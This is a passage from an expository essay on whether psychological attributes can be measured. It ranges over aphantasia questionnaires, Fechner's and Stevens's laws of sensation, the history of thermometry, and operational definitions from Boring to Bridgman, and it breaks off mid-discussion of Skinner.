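Angell found it hard to believe that some people have a form of thought that others lack, but he knew that people's imagery varies. In the late nineteenth century, Francis Galton had asked a hundred educated people to picture their breakfast table from that morning. Some said the image was as clear as the real scene, and others said they had no image. Crump Lab's online textbook chapter *Mental Imagery* points out that Galton could not check these answers. His respondents may have had different experiences, described them badly, or used words such as "clear" differently.

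Adam Zeman and colleagues introduced the term "aphantasia" in 2015 for an inability, or near inability, to form visual images. Researchers usually identify it using the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire (VVIQ), which asks people to imagine four scenes, such as a friend's appearance or a shop front, and to rate four details of each from 1 to 5, for a total score between 16 and 80. A rating of 1 means no image at all ("you only 'know' that you are thinking of an object"), and 5 means an image as vivid as normal vision. Wright, Scott and colleagues gave the VVIQ to 3,049 people in *An international estimate of the prevalence of differing visual imagery abilities* (2024). The lowest rating describes something very like the imageless thoughts that Woodworth reported and Angell could not find.

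Researchers have used different cutoff scores for aphantasia. Wright and colleagues apply the term only to people with the minimum score of 16, and call scores from 17 to 32 "hypophantasia". Other researchers have included everyone who scores up to 23 or up to 32. The table compares Wright and colleagues' results with those of earlier surveys and of a Japanese survey from *Diversity of aphantasia revealed by multiple assessments of visual imagery*.

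| Sample | Score of 16 | Score of 16–23 | Score of 16–32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK (1,288 people) | 0.7% | 2.6% | – |
| UK and US (1,004) | 0.8% | – | 3.9% |
| US (5,010) | – | 1.5% | – |
| 85 nationalities (3,049) | 1.2% | – | 4.2% |
| Japan (2,871) | 0.07% | – | 3.7% |

Raising the cutoff score for aphantasia from 16 to 32 makes it three to five times as common in the UK–US and international samples, and about fifty times as common in the Japanese sample, where only two people scored 16. Much of this increase comes from the counting rule, since changing the cutoff doesn't change anyone's imagery. But the rule cannot explain why a score of 16 was so much rarer in Japan. Japanese people may more often have at least a trace of imagery, or they may be more reluctant to choose the lowest answer sixteen times in a row. The translation may also have affected the scores.

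Very different answers can produce the same total. Someone who finds every detail vague and dim gives sixteen ratings of 2 and scores 32. Someone who can picture a friend perfectly but cannot picture any of the other three scenes gives four ratings of 5 and twelve of 1, and also scores 32. Someone who has no image for fifteen details and a vague one for the sixteenth scores 17, which Wright and colleagues would not count as aphantasia.

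The way researchers ask the question matters even more than the cut-off. In the American survey, 8.9 per cent of people seemed to have aphantasia when they rated their imagery with a single question, compared with 1.5 per cent on the VVIQ. In the Japanese survey, 301 people identified themselves as having reduced imagery, but only 105 scored 32 or less, the highest cut-off, so at least 196 of the 301 scored above it. They may have compared themselves with friends who describe very vivid images, whereas the questionnaire asked them to compare their images with normal vision.

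Some evidence suggests that people who report aphantasia are not just answering cautiously. In 2010 Zeman and colleagues described a retired surveyor who had always enjoyed picturing places and people. He lost the ability after a heart procedure. He was comparing his own experience before and after, so a private meaning of "image" would not explain the change. His memory of his earlier images could have been wrong, but he noticed the loss himself.

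### Images in dreams and images nobody notices

Many people who say they cannot form images also report seeing things in their dreams. Whether they have aphantasia depends on the definition. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* finds that some researchers define it as a lack of voluntary visual images, while others do not mention whether the images are voluntary. A person who has vivid dreams but cannot picture a rose when asked has aphantasia under the first definition, but not under one that requires a lack of all visual images, if dreams count as images. Researchers also disagree about whether the word should cover sounds, smells and other senses.

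This is partly a question of fact, however. Krempel and Monzel, whose work the review discusses, argue that no solid evidence shows that people with aphantasia have normal involuntary imagery. Dreams might depend on different processes from waking images, and people could be mistaken about what they dreamed. Waking people during sleep and asking them at once would make memory errors less likely. If people who cannot picture a rose when asked do have visual dreams, they know from experience what it is like to see something that isn't there, so it is harder to argue that they simply misunderstood the questionnaire.

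The philosopher Bence Nanay has suggested that some people with aphantasia have unconscious images. He uses "mental imagery" for activity in the visual system that represents something without direct stimulation from the eyes, so a person could have imagery and truthfully report seeing nothing. Under Titchener's definition, unconscious images are impossible because an image is an experience.

### Tests that do not use ratings

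Researchers have used binocular rivalry to test imagery without asking people how vivid it is. If one eye sees green vertical stripes and the other sees red horizontal ones, the person usually sees one pattern at a time instead of a blend, and if the display is brief, sees mainly one. Pearson, Clifford and Tong showed in 2008 that imagining one of the patterns for a few seconds beforehand makes people more likely to see it.

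In *The Blind Mind*, Keogh and Pearson (2018) gave this test to fifteen people who said they had aphantasia. Trying to imagine a pattern had almost no effect on which one they saw. People could produce the usual result without any imagery by reporting the pattern they had been told to imagine, so the experimenters included some fake displays in which both patterns were equally visible. Someone doing this would favour the imagined pattern on those displays too.

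The pupil provides another test, because it narrows in bright light and, in most people, narrows slightly when they imagine something bright. Kay, Keogh and colleagues (2022), in *The Pupillary Light Response as a Physiological Index of Aphantasia*, asked 42 people with ordinary imagery and 18 with aphantasia to look at bright or dark shapes and then to imagine them. Both groups' pupils responded normally to the real shapes, but when participants tried to imagine the shapes, only the group with ordinary imagery showed a reliable difference between bright and dark. The pupils of people with aphantasia still widened more when they tried to imagine four shapes instead of one, which suggests they were making an effort.

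These results are good evidence that people with aphantasia differ from others in more than how they use words, since neither test requires them to describe an image. They are weaker evidence about any one person. If someone scores 16 on the VVIQ but has a normal result on the rivalry test, there are at least three possible explanations. The person may have images and fail to notice them, the person may have unconscious imagery in Nanay's sense, or something other than imagery, such as attention to a colour, may have influenced the result. The pupil test has a similar weakness, because reading a word such as "sun" can also narrow the pupil slightly.

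Brain scans have not resolved this. In *Imageless Imagery in Aphantasia Revealed by Early Visual Cortex Decoding* (2025), Chang, Zhang and colleagues scanned people who were trying to imagine patterns of coloured stripes. A computer program could identify which pattern a person was trying to imagine, even in people with aphantasia, from activity in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. When the researchers then trained the program on activity from people looking at the patterns, it could identify what people with ordinary imagery were imagining, but it failed for people with aphantasia. Their brain activity evidently reflected which pattern they had in mind, but in a different form from the one used in seeing.

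Scholz, Monzel and Liu replied in the same year that this counts against unconscious imagery. They argued that if an unconscious image is supposed to be like seeing without the experience, the brain activity should resemble the activity in seeing, and it did not. Someone who uses "imagery" for any information in the visual cortex about an absent pattern can accept the same scans and still say that people with aphantasia have imagery.

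## Can something be measured before people agree on what it is?

Researchers would need to know what a mental image is before they could decide whether a questionnaire, a pupil test or a brain scan detects one best. But much of what they know about mental images comes from tests like these. The same circularity can arise with anything people cannot observe directly, and philosophers of science call it the problem of coordination. Luchetti (2024), in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, describes it as two questions, what a thing is and what counts as measuring it, neither of which seems answerable without an answer to the other.

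Thermometers raise the same problem. People see the length of a column of liquid and infer the temperature from it, using a rule that gives a temperature for every length. To check the rule, they would already have to know the temperatures, which the thermometer was supposed to supply. Physicists eventually found a way to deal with the problem, so psychologists and philosophers often ask whether psychology could do the same. Psychologists had met the problem early, when they tried to measure how strong a sensation is.

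### Fechner's equal steps

The German scientist Gustav Fechner wanted to measure how heavy a weight feels or how loud a tone sounds. He could measure the physical stimulus and find out when a person noticed a change in it. The physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber had already found that the just noticeable difference is roughly a constant fraction of the starting amount. In *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860), Fechner turned this finding into a scale of sensation. To do so, he had to assume that every just noticeable difference is an equal step in sensation and that the steps add up, as centimetres do.

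Suppose the fraction is c, so that each step multiplies the intensity of the stimulus by 1 + c. Sensation begins at the threshold, the weakest stimulus a person can detect, which has the intensity I₀. After n steps, the intensity is

I = I₀ × (1 + c)ⁿ

and solving for n gives

n = log(I / I₀) / log(1 + c)

If every step adds the same amount of sensation, the strength of the sensation, S, is proportional to n. Since log(1 + c) is a constant, this means that

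S = k log(I / I₀)

where k depends only on the units. This is Fechner's law. Külpe later counted greys with essentially the same formula, but Fechner took the number of steps to be the amount of sensation. Fechner's own derivation used calculus and treated the steps as extremely small. He illustrated it with a table of logarithms, in which going from 10 to 11, from 100 to 110 or from 1,000 to 1,100 always adds the same 0.0414.

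If a listener can just notice an intensity increase of one part in ten, a tone at 100 times the threshold intensity is about 48 such steps above the threshold, and a tone at 1,000 times is about 72. The second sensation is therefore 1.5 times as strong as the first. A listener who can notice an increase of one part in twenty would need about twice as many steps to reach each tone, but the ratio would still be 1.5.

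The formula's logarithm is negative below the threshold, and Fechner took the negative values to represent unconscious sensations. He also knew that Weber's law holds only within limits. He compared it to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which astronomers find useful even though the planets deviate from them slightly.

To test his scale, Fechner repeatedly lifted pairs of containers and judged which was heavier, using himself as the only subject. According to Luchetti, he could rely on one person because he assumed that all human bodies respond to stimuli in the same way. He therefore didn't check his judgments against other people's, the way a physicist would check one thermometer against others.

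His critics mostly attacked the claim that the steps are equal. Two steps can be equally hard to notice without being equally large. A bathroom scale with a sticky needle might move only when the load changes by a tenth. The smallest change it registers would then be 1 kilogram at a load of 10 kilograms and 10 kilograms at a load of 100, which are clearly different amounts. Other critics, including William James, denied that sensations have parts that could add up. For example, a feeling of scarlet does not seem to contain several feelings of pink.

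In *My own viewpoint on mental measurement* (1887), a paper from the last year of his life, Fechner maintained that all measurement works by adding magnitudes that people have judged equal. This fairly describes how someone marks off a ruler, but the equality of two centimetres can also be checked by laying one against the other. Nobody can check in this way whether the step between two faint tones equals the step between two loud ones.

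### Asking people how loud a tone is

S. S. Stevens, whose listeners had matched tones for volume and density, thought that people could judge the strength of a sensation directly. In one of his methods, a listener decides whether one sound is half or twice as loud as another. In a later one, the listener gives each sound a number in proportion to how loud it seems. The results fitted a different formula, now called Stevens's power law:

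S = k × Iᵃ

The exponent a depends on the sense. RIT's *Stevens' Power Law* gives 0.67 for loudness when the physical measure is sound pressure. Intensity rises with the square of pressure, so the exponent for intensity is half as large, or roughly 0.3. With an exponent of 0.3, loudness doubles whenever intensity rises tenfold.

Stevens summed up his law as equal stimulus ratios producing equal sensation ratios, whereas under Fechner's law they produce equal sensation differences. The table assigns a loudness of 1 on both scales to a tone at 10 times threshold.

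| Intensity (times threshold) | Loudness by Fechner's law | Loudness by Stevens's law (exponent 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 8 |

The two laws give the same result for the first tenfold increase in the table but different results after that. Raising the tone from 100 to 1,000 times threshold multiplies the sensation by 1.5 under Fechner's law and by 2 under Stevens's.

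Stevens concluded that just noticeable differences are not equal steps. Under his law, a ten per cent increase in intensity makes any tone about three per cent louder. Because three per cent of a greater loudness is a larger amount, the same increase adds about eight times as much loudness to a tone at 10,000 times the threshold intensity as to one at 10 times.

This refutes Fechner only if the numbers people give are proportional to the loudness they hear. Suppose loudness rises as Fechner claimed, from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, but people call a sound "twice as loud" whenever it has gone up by one unit. They would then report 1, 2, 4 and 8, as Stevens's law predicts. Stevens could ask why people would use numbers so strangely, but he could not rule it out from their reports alone.

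Avoiding numerical judgments does not settle the question either. Suppose people adjust a light until it looks as bright as a tone sounds loud, and do this for many tones. The matching intensities will lie on a straight line on logarithmic scales if both sensations follow power laws, but also if both follow Fechner's law. A straight line would therefore be strong evidence that people's judgments are orderly, but it would not help in choosing between the two formulas.

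Stevens's power law has practical uses, such as predicting from physical measurements how loud a complicated noise will sound. Many psychophysicists followed Stevens. Dzhafarov and Colonius, who admire Fechner's theory, complain that these psychophysicists remember Fechner mainly for his methods of measuring thresholds. Luchetti notes that psychophysicists still debate whether Fechner's law and the power law are compatible.

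### The British Association committee

Long before he published the power law, Stevens helped create the sone scale, which assigns numbers to loudness based on listeners' judgments of ratios. The British Association for the Advancement of Science had appointed a committee of physicists and psychologists in 1932 to decide whether anyone could make "quantitative estimates of sensory events", and the sone scale became its test case. In the committee's interim report of 1938, one member complained that the others had not changed their minds. The 19 members still disagreed in the final report of 1940.

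The strictest members followed the physicist Norman Campbell. *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement* (Reese, 1943) explains his theory in detail. Campbell first required that people can put things in order by experiment. If A is greater than B and B is greater than C, then A must turn out greater than C, and things equal to the same thing must be equal to each other. He also required a physical operation that works like addition. Weight easily meets both requirements, because a balance shows which of two objects is heavier, and two 1-kilogram weights in one pan balance a 2-kilogram weight in the other.

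The Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which, fails even the first requirement. Some pairs of minerals cannot scratch each other, yet one can scratch a third mineral that the other cannot. Judgments of whether two greys look alike can fail in the same way. Adding sensations is harder still. Playing two equally intense noises together doubles the physical intensity of one, but by Stevens's law the sound is only about 23 per cent louder. One committee member concluded that any law relating the strength of a sensation to its stimulus was meaningless until someone explained what it would mean to add sensations.

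J. Guild, who took the most extreme position, accused psychologists of spoiling a useful word by applying "measurement" to things it did not describe. Psychologists could have answered that complaint by choosing another word, but the members did not see their disagreement as purely verbal, since the final report stated that some of them, perhaps all, might change their minds if new facts came to light. No experimental method then in general use could establish such facts.

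Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that the real issue was the meaning of "measurement". He proposed calling any assignment of numerals to things according to a rule "measurement", and then asking what kind of scale the rule produces. He distinguished four kinds of scale by how the numbers can be changed without invalidating the scale.

| Scale | What the numbers show | Permitted change | Example |
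|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | same or different | swap the labels | football shirts |
| Ordinal | order | anything that keeps the order | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | equal differences | multiply by a positive constant and add a constant | Celsius temperature |
| Ratio | equal ratios | multiply by a positive constant | length |

The ratio between two temperatures depends on where the scale puts zero. 20°C is twice 10°C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees. Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists used were only ordinal, meaning that they gave the order of things but not the size of the differences, so strictly psychologists should not calculate averages from them. He accepted the practice because it often gave useful results, but warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. His warning applies to any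 questionnaire whose score is a sum of ratings from 1 to 5.

Stevens also denied that measurement needs physical addition. With three suitably built balances, he wrote, one could make a complete set of standard weights without putting two in the same pan. This answers the strictest version of Campbell's demand, but whether the sone scale is a ratio scale is still an empirical question. To test it, one could ask listeners to halve a tone's loudness twice, then compare the result with a tone they set directly to a quarter of the original loudness. If the two settings differed systematically, the listeners could not be using both "half" and "quarter" in their arithmetic sense.

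Campbell had raised a similar objection. According to *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, he asked why psychologists did not accept that their numerical measurements of loudness were inconsistent with one another and could not be the basis of measurement. Stevens replied that Campbell might as well have asked psychologists to go quietly off to limbo. But a broader definition of measurement would not remove the inconsistency.

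### How physicists chose a thermometer

Temperature is the standard example of a quantity that people learned to measure before they understood it. The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang tells the story in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), and NYU lecture slides of the same title reproduce many of his tables. By the eighteenth century, thermometer makers widely used two fixed points, the freezing and boiling points of water. They marked these on the glass as 0 and 100 and divided the distance between them into equal parts. Thermometers with different liquids therefore agreed at 0 and 100 but gave different readings in between.

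| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

At most one of these liquids could expand evenly with temperature. One could declare each thermometer correct by definition for its own kind of temperature, but then there would be as many temperatures as liquids.

In 1772 the Swiss scientist Jean-André De Luc published a test of thermometers in which the correct reading could, it seemed, be worked out without a thermometer. Mixing equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points should produce a temperature exactly halfway between them, which was 40 on De Luc's 80-degree scale. His mercury thermometer read 38.6, his alcohol thermometer 33.7 and his water thermometer 19.2. He used other mixtures to check other points on the scale, and mercury came closest.

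But De Luc had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat whether the water is cold or hot. The chemist John Dalton disagreed and argued that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy, working from a different theory of heat, thought they were colder. To find out who was right, one would have to measure how much heat water needs for each degree, and that requires a thermometer with equal degrees.

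Other scientists preferred air thermometers. In 1802 Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac and Dalton reported that all gases expand by the same fraction when heated by the same amount. This made gases seem reliable for measuring temperature, but they could all expand unevenly in the same way. Pierre-Simon Laplace tried to show that they expand evenly, using a theory in which heat was a fluid that made the particles of a gas repel each other, but nobody could observe the fluid or check the forces he assigned to it.

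In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tried to rely on as little theory as possible. He reasoned that if thermometers of one type give true temperatures, they must agree with one another, a requirement Chang calls comparability. Regnault made mercury thermometers from different kinds of glass and compared them with an air thermometer at high temperatures. These are some of his results in degrees Celsius.

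| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

At the highest temperature, the two mercury thermometers differed by 6.5 degrees. Regnault then compared air thermometers containing air at different densities. At freezing point, the pressure was about 763 millimetres of mercury in one and about 583 in the other. Up to about 340°C, they never differed by more than 0.3 degrees. He decided to use only air thermometers for temperatures above 100°C.

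Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) stresses that this did not prove the air thermometer correct. Agreement is a minimum requirement, and instruments can agree because they share an error. Regnault also found that a thermometer containing a sulphurous gas differed from the air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at about 320°C, so at least one of the two gases was not expanding evenly. Chang points out that the test could have failed to single out one type of thermometer, because every type might have failed or several might have passed while disagreeing with one another.

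Regnault even had to use a mercury thermometer inside his apparatus, to find the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes. Chang defends this, arguing that the tubes held so little air that an error would have made little difference, and that mercury thermometers were reliable enough at the moderate temperatures there. He also argues that the test was whether the final readings agreed, however Regnault had obtained them.

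The test also assumes that a real physical property has only one value in a given situation. According to Chang, neither logic nor experiment can prove this, but it is hard to see how anyone could treat temperature as a property of the water while allowing the same water to have two temperatures at once.

Physicists later improved the concept of temperature as well as the thermometer. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a definition of temperature based on the theory of heat engines, which did not depend on how any particular substance expands. After he revised it, he and James Joule used experiments on gases to estimate how far an air thermometer departed from the new scale. Their method was still partly circular because the experiments required ordinary thermometers, but these were already good enough to keep the remaining errors small.

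People can start with a rough standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. Chang calls this process "epistemic iteration". Before there were thermometers, people judged temperature by touch, and they trusted early instruments partly because the liquid rose when things felt warmer. Later they trusted the instruments over touch. Lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to a hand that has been in cold water, and we now say that touch is a mistaken guide to the temperature in this case.

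### Michell, Borsboom and Chang

Philosophers and psychologists have drawn different lessons about what psychologists need before they can claim to measure something.

The psychologist Joel Michell holds that researchers must show that an attribute is quantitative before they can measure it. Ranking things is not enough, since people can rank essays from best to worst even if there are no equal units of essay quality. According to *Causal complexity and psychological measurement* (Eronen, 2024), Michell and other critics think psychologists have never shown that attributes such as intelligence are quantitative, and so have no good reason to believe that they are measuring anything. Michell traces the mistake to Fechner, who chose a unit of sensation without first checking that sensation is quantitative.

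Psychologists have a better chance of meeting his demand than Campbell's, because they can now test for additive structure without physically adding sensations. *Representational Measurement Theory*, a survey of fifty years of such work, concludes that models from classical physics mostly do not suit psychology, as the older critics argued, but that they were wrong to think this made sound psychological measurement impossible.

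Here is how one such test works. Suppose a listener wears headphones that play a tone at separate levels in each ear, and the total loudness is the sum of what each ear contributes. Call three levels in the left ear a, b and c, and three in the right ear x, y and z. The listener finds a with x at least as loud as b with y, and b with z at least as loud as c with x. In terms of loudness, this means that

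a + x ≥ b + y and b + z ≥ c + x

Adding the two and cancelling b and x gives

a + z ≥ c + y

So the listener must also find a with z at least as loud as c with y. If listeners consistently say the opposite, the two ears' contributions to loudness are not additive. The listener never has to give a number or judge a ratio, so this test avoids the weakness of Stevens's methods. Many successful predictions with different levels would be good evidence that loudness is quantitative, though a single one would not prove it.

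Physicists used thermometers long before they could show that temperature was a quantity, which seems to count against Michell. He could reply that they were entitled to try, but did not know they were measuring temperature until they had the evidence. On this reading, his complaint is about psychologists who stopped looking for such evidence.

In a 2004 paper, the psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues argued that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. By this standard, a test can be valid before researchers agree on a theory. Early thermometers were valid because temperature made the mercury rise, even though nobody yet understood temperature or could prove that the thermometers measured it.

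An instrument can meet Borsboom's condition and still measure badly. Temperature causes the changes in a water thermometer, but water shrinks slightly as it warms from 0 to 4°C and then expands, so the thermometer can give the same reading at two temperatures. In psychology, the harder task is to show that the attribute exists at all. Hoyle, Borsboom and Tay (2025), in *Measuring Constructs*, call well-delineated constructs essential for rigorous research in social psychology. A construct is an attribute that researchers infer from test results, so they may need some early, unreliable results before they can define its boundaries.

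Chang's followers are the most willing to begin without a clear concept. Luchetti argues that Fechner's scale was a successful first step, even though Stevens later found fault with it. The scale gave psychologists something definite to test and eventually revise. This argument fits the history well, but a successful first step is much easier to recognise afterwards. In 1900 a psychologist could likewise have defended Wundt's three dimensions of feeling as a rough beginning that later work would improve. Chang's account explains how a circle can lead to progress, but it gives researchers only limited help in telling whether their own will.

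### Is the mind enough like temperature?

Bringmann and Eronen (2016), in *Heating up the measurement debate*, argued from the history of temperature measurement that psychologists should study the causal process that produces a score, pay more attention to whether different methods give the same result, and accept that good science can begin with fairly bad measurements. *The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology* also uses thermometry as a model, and attributes some of psychology's slow progress to researchers not recognising the problem of coordination.

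In a 2024 paper, Eronen is more pessimistic about how closely psychology can follow physics. He adopts a weaker version of Borsboom's condition, requiring only that the attribute be one cause of the score, and argues that psychologists usually have no good reason to think even this is true. One of his examples is "impaired concentration", a symptom often included in questionnaires for mental disorders. Patients use the phrase for having a blank mind, being interrupted by unwanted thoughts, and drifting off topic. If these have different causes and effects, no single thing called impaired concentration produces the scores.

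A statistical analysis of the answers is not enough to establish what a test measures. For example, people who score well on one intelligence test tend to score well on others, and psychologists long explained this by a single general ability. But the same pattern could arise if several separate abilities strengthened one another as a child develops. Eronen thinks psychologists need clearer concepts and better knowledge of causes, and that the complexity of the brain makes both hard to get. He accepts that psychological measurements can be useful, but denies that they work the same way as measurements in physics.

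His diagnosis of "impaired concentration" is convincing, but an ambiguous concept need not block measurement permanently. Scientists once did not clearly distinguish temperature from heat. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Black found that melting ice absorbs a lot of heat while a thermometer in it stays at the same reading. Thermometer readings helped show that people had been using one word for two things, before anyone had a satisfactory theory of either.

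The physicists had advantages that psychologists often lack. Anyone with ice and a fire could reproduce the fixed points, at least roughly, and several people could look at the same column of mercury. Psychologists have no fixed point like melting ice for sadness or the vividness of images. When people rate their own experience, each person is both the thing under study and the instrument, as Luchetti points out, and nobody else can observe the experience to check the rating.

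Regnault's test is therefore harder to apply in psychology, and easier to pass for the wrong reason. If he had used only one kind of glass, his mercury thermometers might have agreed well, and he would have missed the disagreement between thermometers made of different glass. Observers at one introspective laboratory could similarly agree because they had all had the same training. Comparing reports from Cornell and Würzburg, or from Nafe's observers and Young's, was more informative, and these often differed. Regnault could respond to disagreement by switching from mercury to air at high temperatures, but the introspective psychologists had no second instrument that both sides trusted.

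Loudness is closer to temperature than most psychological attributes are. Experimenters can control the sound precisely, most listeners agree about which of two clearly different tones is louder, and each person's hearing threshold provides a rough fixed point. Psychologists could therefore make progress while they still disagreed about Fechner's equal steps. To measure impaired concentration, they would first have to find out whether it is one thing or several. They could ask people separately about blankness, unwanted thoughts and drifting, then see whether anything changes one without the others. If a dull task made people drift but did not bring on unwanted thoughts, psychologists would have a reason to measure the two separately, even without an agreed definition of either.

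## Does defining a concept by its test end the disagreement?

Psychologists who want to know whether a dull task makes people drift off topic must first decide what counts as drifting. They could define it by a test, so that "drifting" means missing more than a certain number of signals in a ten-minute task. Anyone could then run the task and count the misses, without having to agree on what drifting is like. Several psychologists hoped that such definitions would end the disputes about basic concepts. Watson proposed the more drastic remedy of dropping the mental terms.

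### Watson's remedy and Titchener's reply

Watson believed that he could write a psychology without using words such as "consciousness", "mind" or "imagery", describing only stimuli, responses and habits. In the finished science, a psychologist would be able to predict the response from the stimulus and work out the stimulus from the response. He had already studied birds this way on the Tortugas, a group of islands off Florida. He watched what they did, reared young ones to separate habit from heredity, and used nests and eggs as stimuli to influence their behaviour. He wrote that he would have studied an educated European in the same way, though it would have taken several lifetimes.

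In a second article of 1913, Watson denied that images exist. He proposed that thinking consists mainly of tiny movements of the larynx and that feeling consists of changes in the sex organs. Titchener (1914) replied to both articles in *On "Psychology as the Behaviorist Views It"*.

Titchener mainly argued that behaviourism could not replace the psychology of experience because it did not answer the same questions. Even if Watson completed his whole programme, psychologists interested in experience could start where he had left off. For example, they might know every response people make to orange light and still ask whether orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow. Titchener is right that dropping a word does not answer the questions people used it to ask. But Watson objected that introspection could not answer them either, and Titchener mostly replied by asking for more time. Psychology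 had been experimental for only about fifty years and had few researchers. In a count of five years of publications, there were 9.5 experimental papers in physics and 44 in chemistry for every one in psychology.

He also argued that Watson still relied on concepts that Watson himself had rejected. Watson looked for movements of the larynx because he already knew that people think. If the larynx had turned out to be still during thought, his assumptions would have required him to look for the movements elsewhere in the body. So finding movements in the larynx would not show that the assumptions were true. This is a strong objection, because anyone who wants to show that thinking is a movement needs a way to tell when a person is thinking that doesn't depend on the movement.

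Watson had conceded that a few people might have images now and then, but held that these people needed them no more than a few extra hairs. Titchener answered that if even one image exists, a science of behaviour has to account for it. He cited a study of memory that, by its author's estimate, involved about 200,000 images. That figure would not have persuaded Watson, because it came from the observers' own reports.

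In a footnote, Titchener wrote that Watson could easily learn to make the judgments of clearness that Cornell asked of its observers. Whether Watson would accept Cornell's interpretation of them was a different question. People can therefore agree on a procedure, and even on its results, while disagreeing about what it measures.

### Intelligence as what the tests test

Many people took intelligence tests before there was any agreement on what intelligence is. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published a symposium of invited experts' views on the question. Lewis Terman associated intelligence with abstract thinking, while Edward Thorndike described it as the power to give good responses from the standpoint of truth. According to *Can Intelligence Be Measured?*, an article for general readers, some psychologists defined intelligence as the capacity to adapt quickly and effectively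 to new situations, and others declined to define it.

The journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) warned in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* that because an intelligence test gives its results as numbers, people could easily mistake it for something like a ruler or a pair of scales. People had learned to isolate length and weight, he wrote, whether they were measuring soldiers, bricks or molecules of chlorine, but nobody had isolated intelligence in this way.

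In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), Boring proposed starting from the tests. Anyone who gave them to a large group, he said, would find that people's scores differ widely but change little when they take the same test again. Another test would show roughly the same differences between people. Children improve on average until about the age of fourteen, but keep roughly the same rank among other children. He concluded that "intelligence is what the tests test", at least for the time being.

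Boring called this a narrow definition and wished that psychologists had chosen a more technical word. He wanted them to use the definition only until further observation allowed them to extend it. It also helped answer a popular alarm. Army psychologists had found that the average American adult had a "mental age" of about fourteen, and some people concluded that the United States was a nation of fourteen-year-olds. On Boring's definition, the finding meant only that people stop improving on these tests at about fourteen. Their knowledge and skills presumably went on growing. He remarked that in height, Americans were a nation of twenty-year-olds. The army also had competent surgeons with low scores, which is puzzling only if the scores are taken to describe the whole mind.

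But Boring soon had to go beyond this definition. Suppose one pupil does better than another on one intelligence test and worse on a second. If intelligence is whatever the tests test, we can't say which pupil is more intelligent. Boring proposed that each test measures a special ability, such as arithmetic, together with a "common factor", which is intelligence. If an ability correlated 60 per cent with the tests, he suggested thinking of it as 60 per cent intelligence and 40 per cent something else. (Statisticians would now square the correlation and say that the two share 36 per cent of their variation.) The common factor is an explanation of why the scores agree, and it could be wrong even if every score is accurate.

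He also compared intelligence to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time. He used this comparison to answer the complaint that the tests were unfair to people who work slowly but accurately. If intelligence is like power, he argued, slow workers have less of it. But speed matters in this definition because the testers had set time limits. With longer limits, the same people might have ranked differently, and the new ranking would have been equally valid under the definition.

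### Bridgman's many lengths

The physicist Percy Bridgman turned this way of defining things into a general principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he had a practical reason to worry about measurement, because all the existing gauges broke down when he produced pressures in his Harvard laboratory nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had before. He had to devise new ways of measuring pressure before he could say how high he had gone.

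In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". A definition that fixes a concept by the procedure used to measure it became known as an operational definition. Bridgman's main example was length. We measure a table with a ruler, but we calculate the distance to the moon from the time light takes to go there and back, and the distance to faraway stars requires still more complicated reasoning. Bridgman concluded that length measured by each procedure is, strictly speaking, a different concept and should have a different name. He allowed scientists to keep one name for convenience if the procedures gave the same results wherever both could be used.

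Bridgman thought physicists had got into trouble by ignoring such differences. They had assumed that "at the same time" means the same for two events in one place as for two events far apart. Einstein pointed out that judging whether distant events are simultaneous requires its own procedure, such as checking whether light from both reaches the midpoint together. Bridgman believed that if physicists had asked how they would make that judgment, they would never have needed Einstein's revolution.

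Bridgman did not intend to found a school. He later said he had "created a Frankenstein", and he disliked the word "operationalism" because it suggested a dogma.

### Operational definitions at Harvard

Psychologists took up the idea more enthusiastically than physicists did. In two 1935 papers, Stevens argued that psychologists should define all their concepts by public, repeatable operations. Hardcastle (1995) interprets this as a method for reaching agreement, which Stevens thought essential to science.

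Experience is not public, so Stevens concentrated on what observers can tell apart. If a listener reports that two tones differ, an experimenter can record the answer and another laboratory can repeat the trial. Douglas McGregor, another student of Boring's, argued in the same year that physicists also depend on such judgments. Someone who measures an object as ten centimetres long has failed to see any difference between its length and ten centimetres on the ruler. On this view, an observer in a psychological experiment is a physical system, and an experimenter can test which differences it detects, much as one tests a kitchen scale by adding flour.

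Defining a concept by its test removes some of the older disputes, but only by narrowing the subject. Two psychologists can agree on the size of a just noticeable difference without agreeing on what a sensation is. In 1930 the psychologist H. M. Johnson applied Bridgman's method to Fechner's law, in which a number supposedly gives the strength of a sensation. Johnson pointed out that the number comes from physical measurements and a calculation. To claim that it also gives the intensity of an experience, one would have to measure that intensity separately and show that the two agree.

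B. F. Skinner, then a graduate student at Harvard, used operational definitions for a different purpose. Earlier writers had described reflexes as involuntary or unconscious. He defined a reflex as an observed correlation between a stimulus and a response. He also timed how hungry rats ate over two hours and found that the amount followed a simple formula,

N = K × tⁿ

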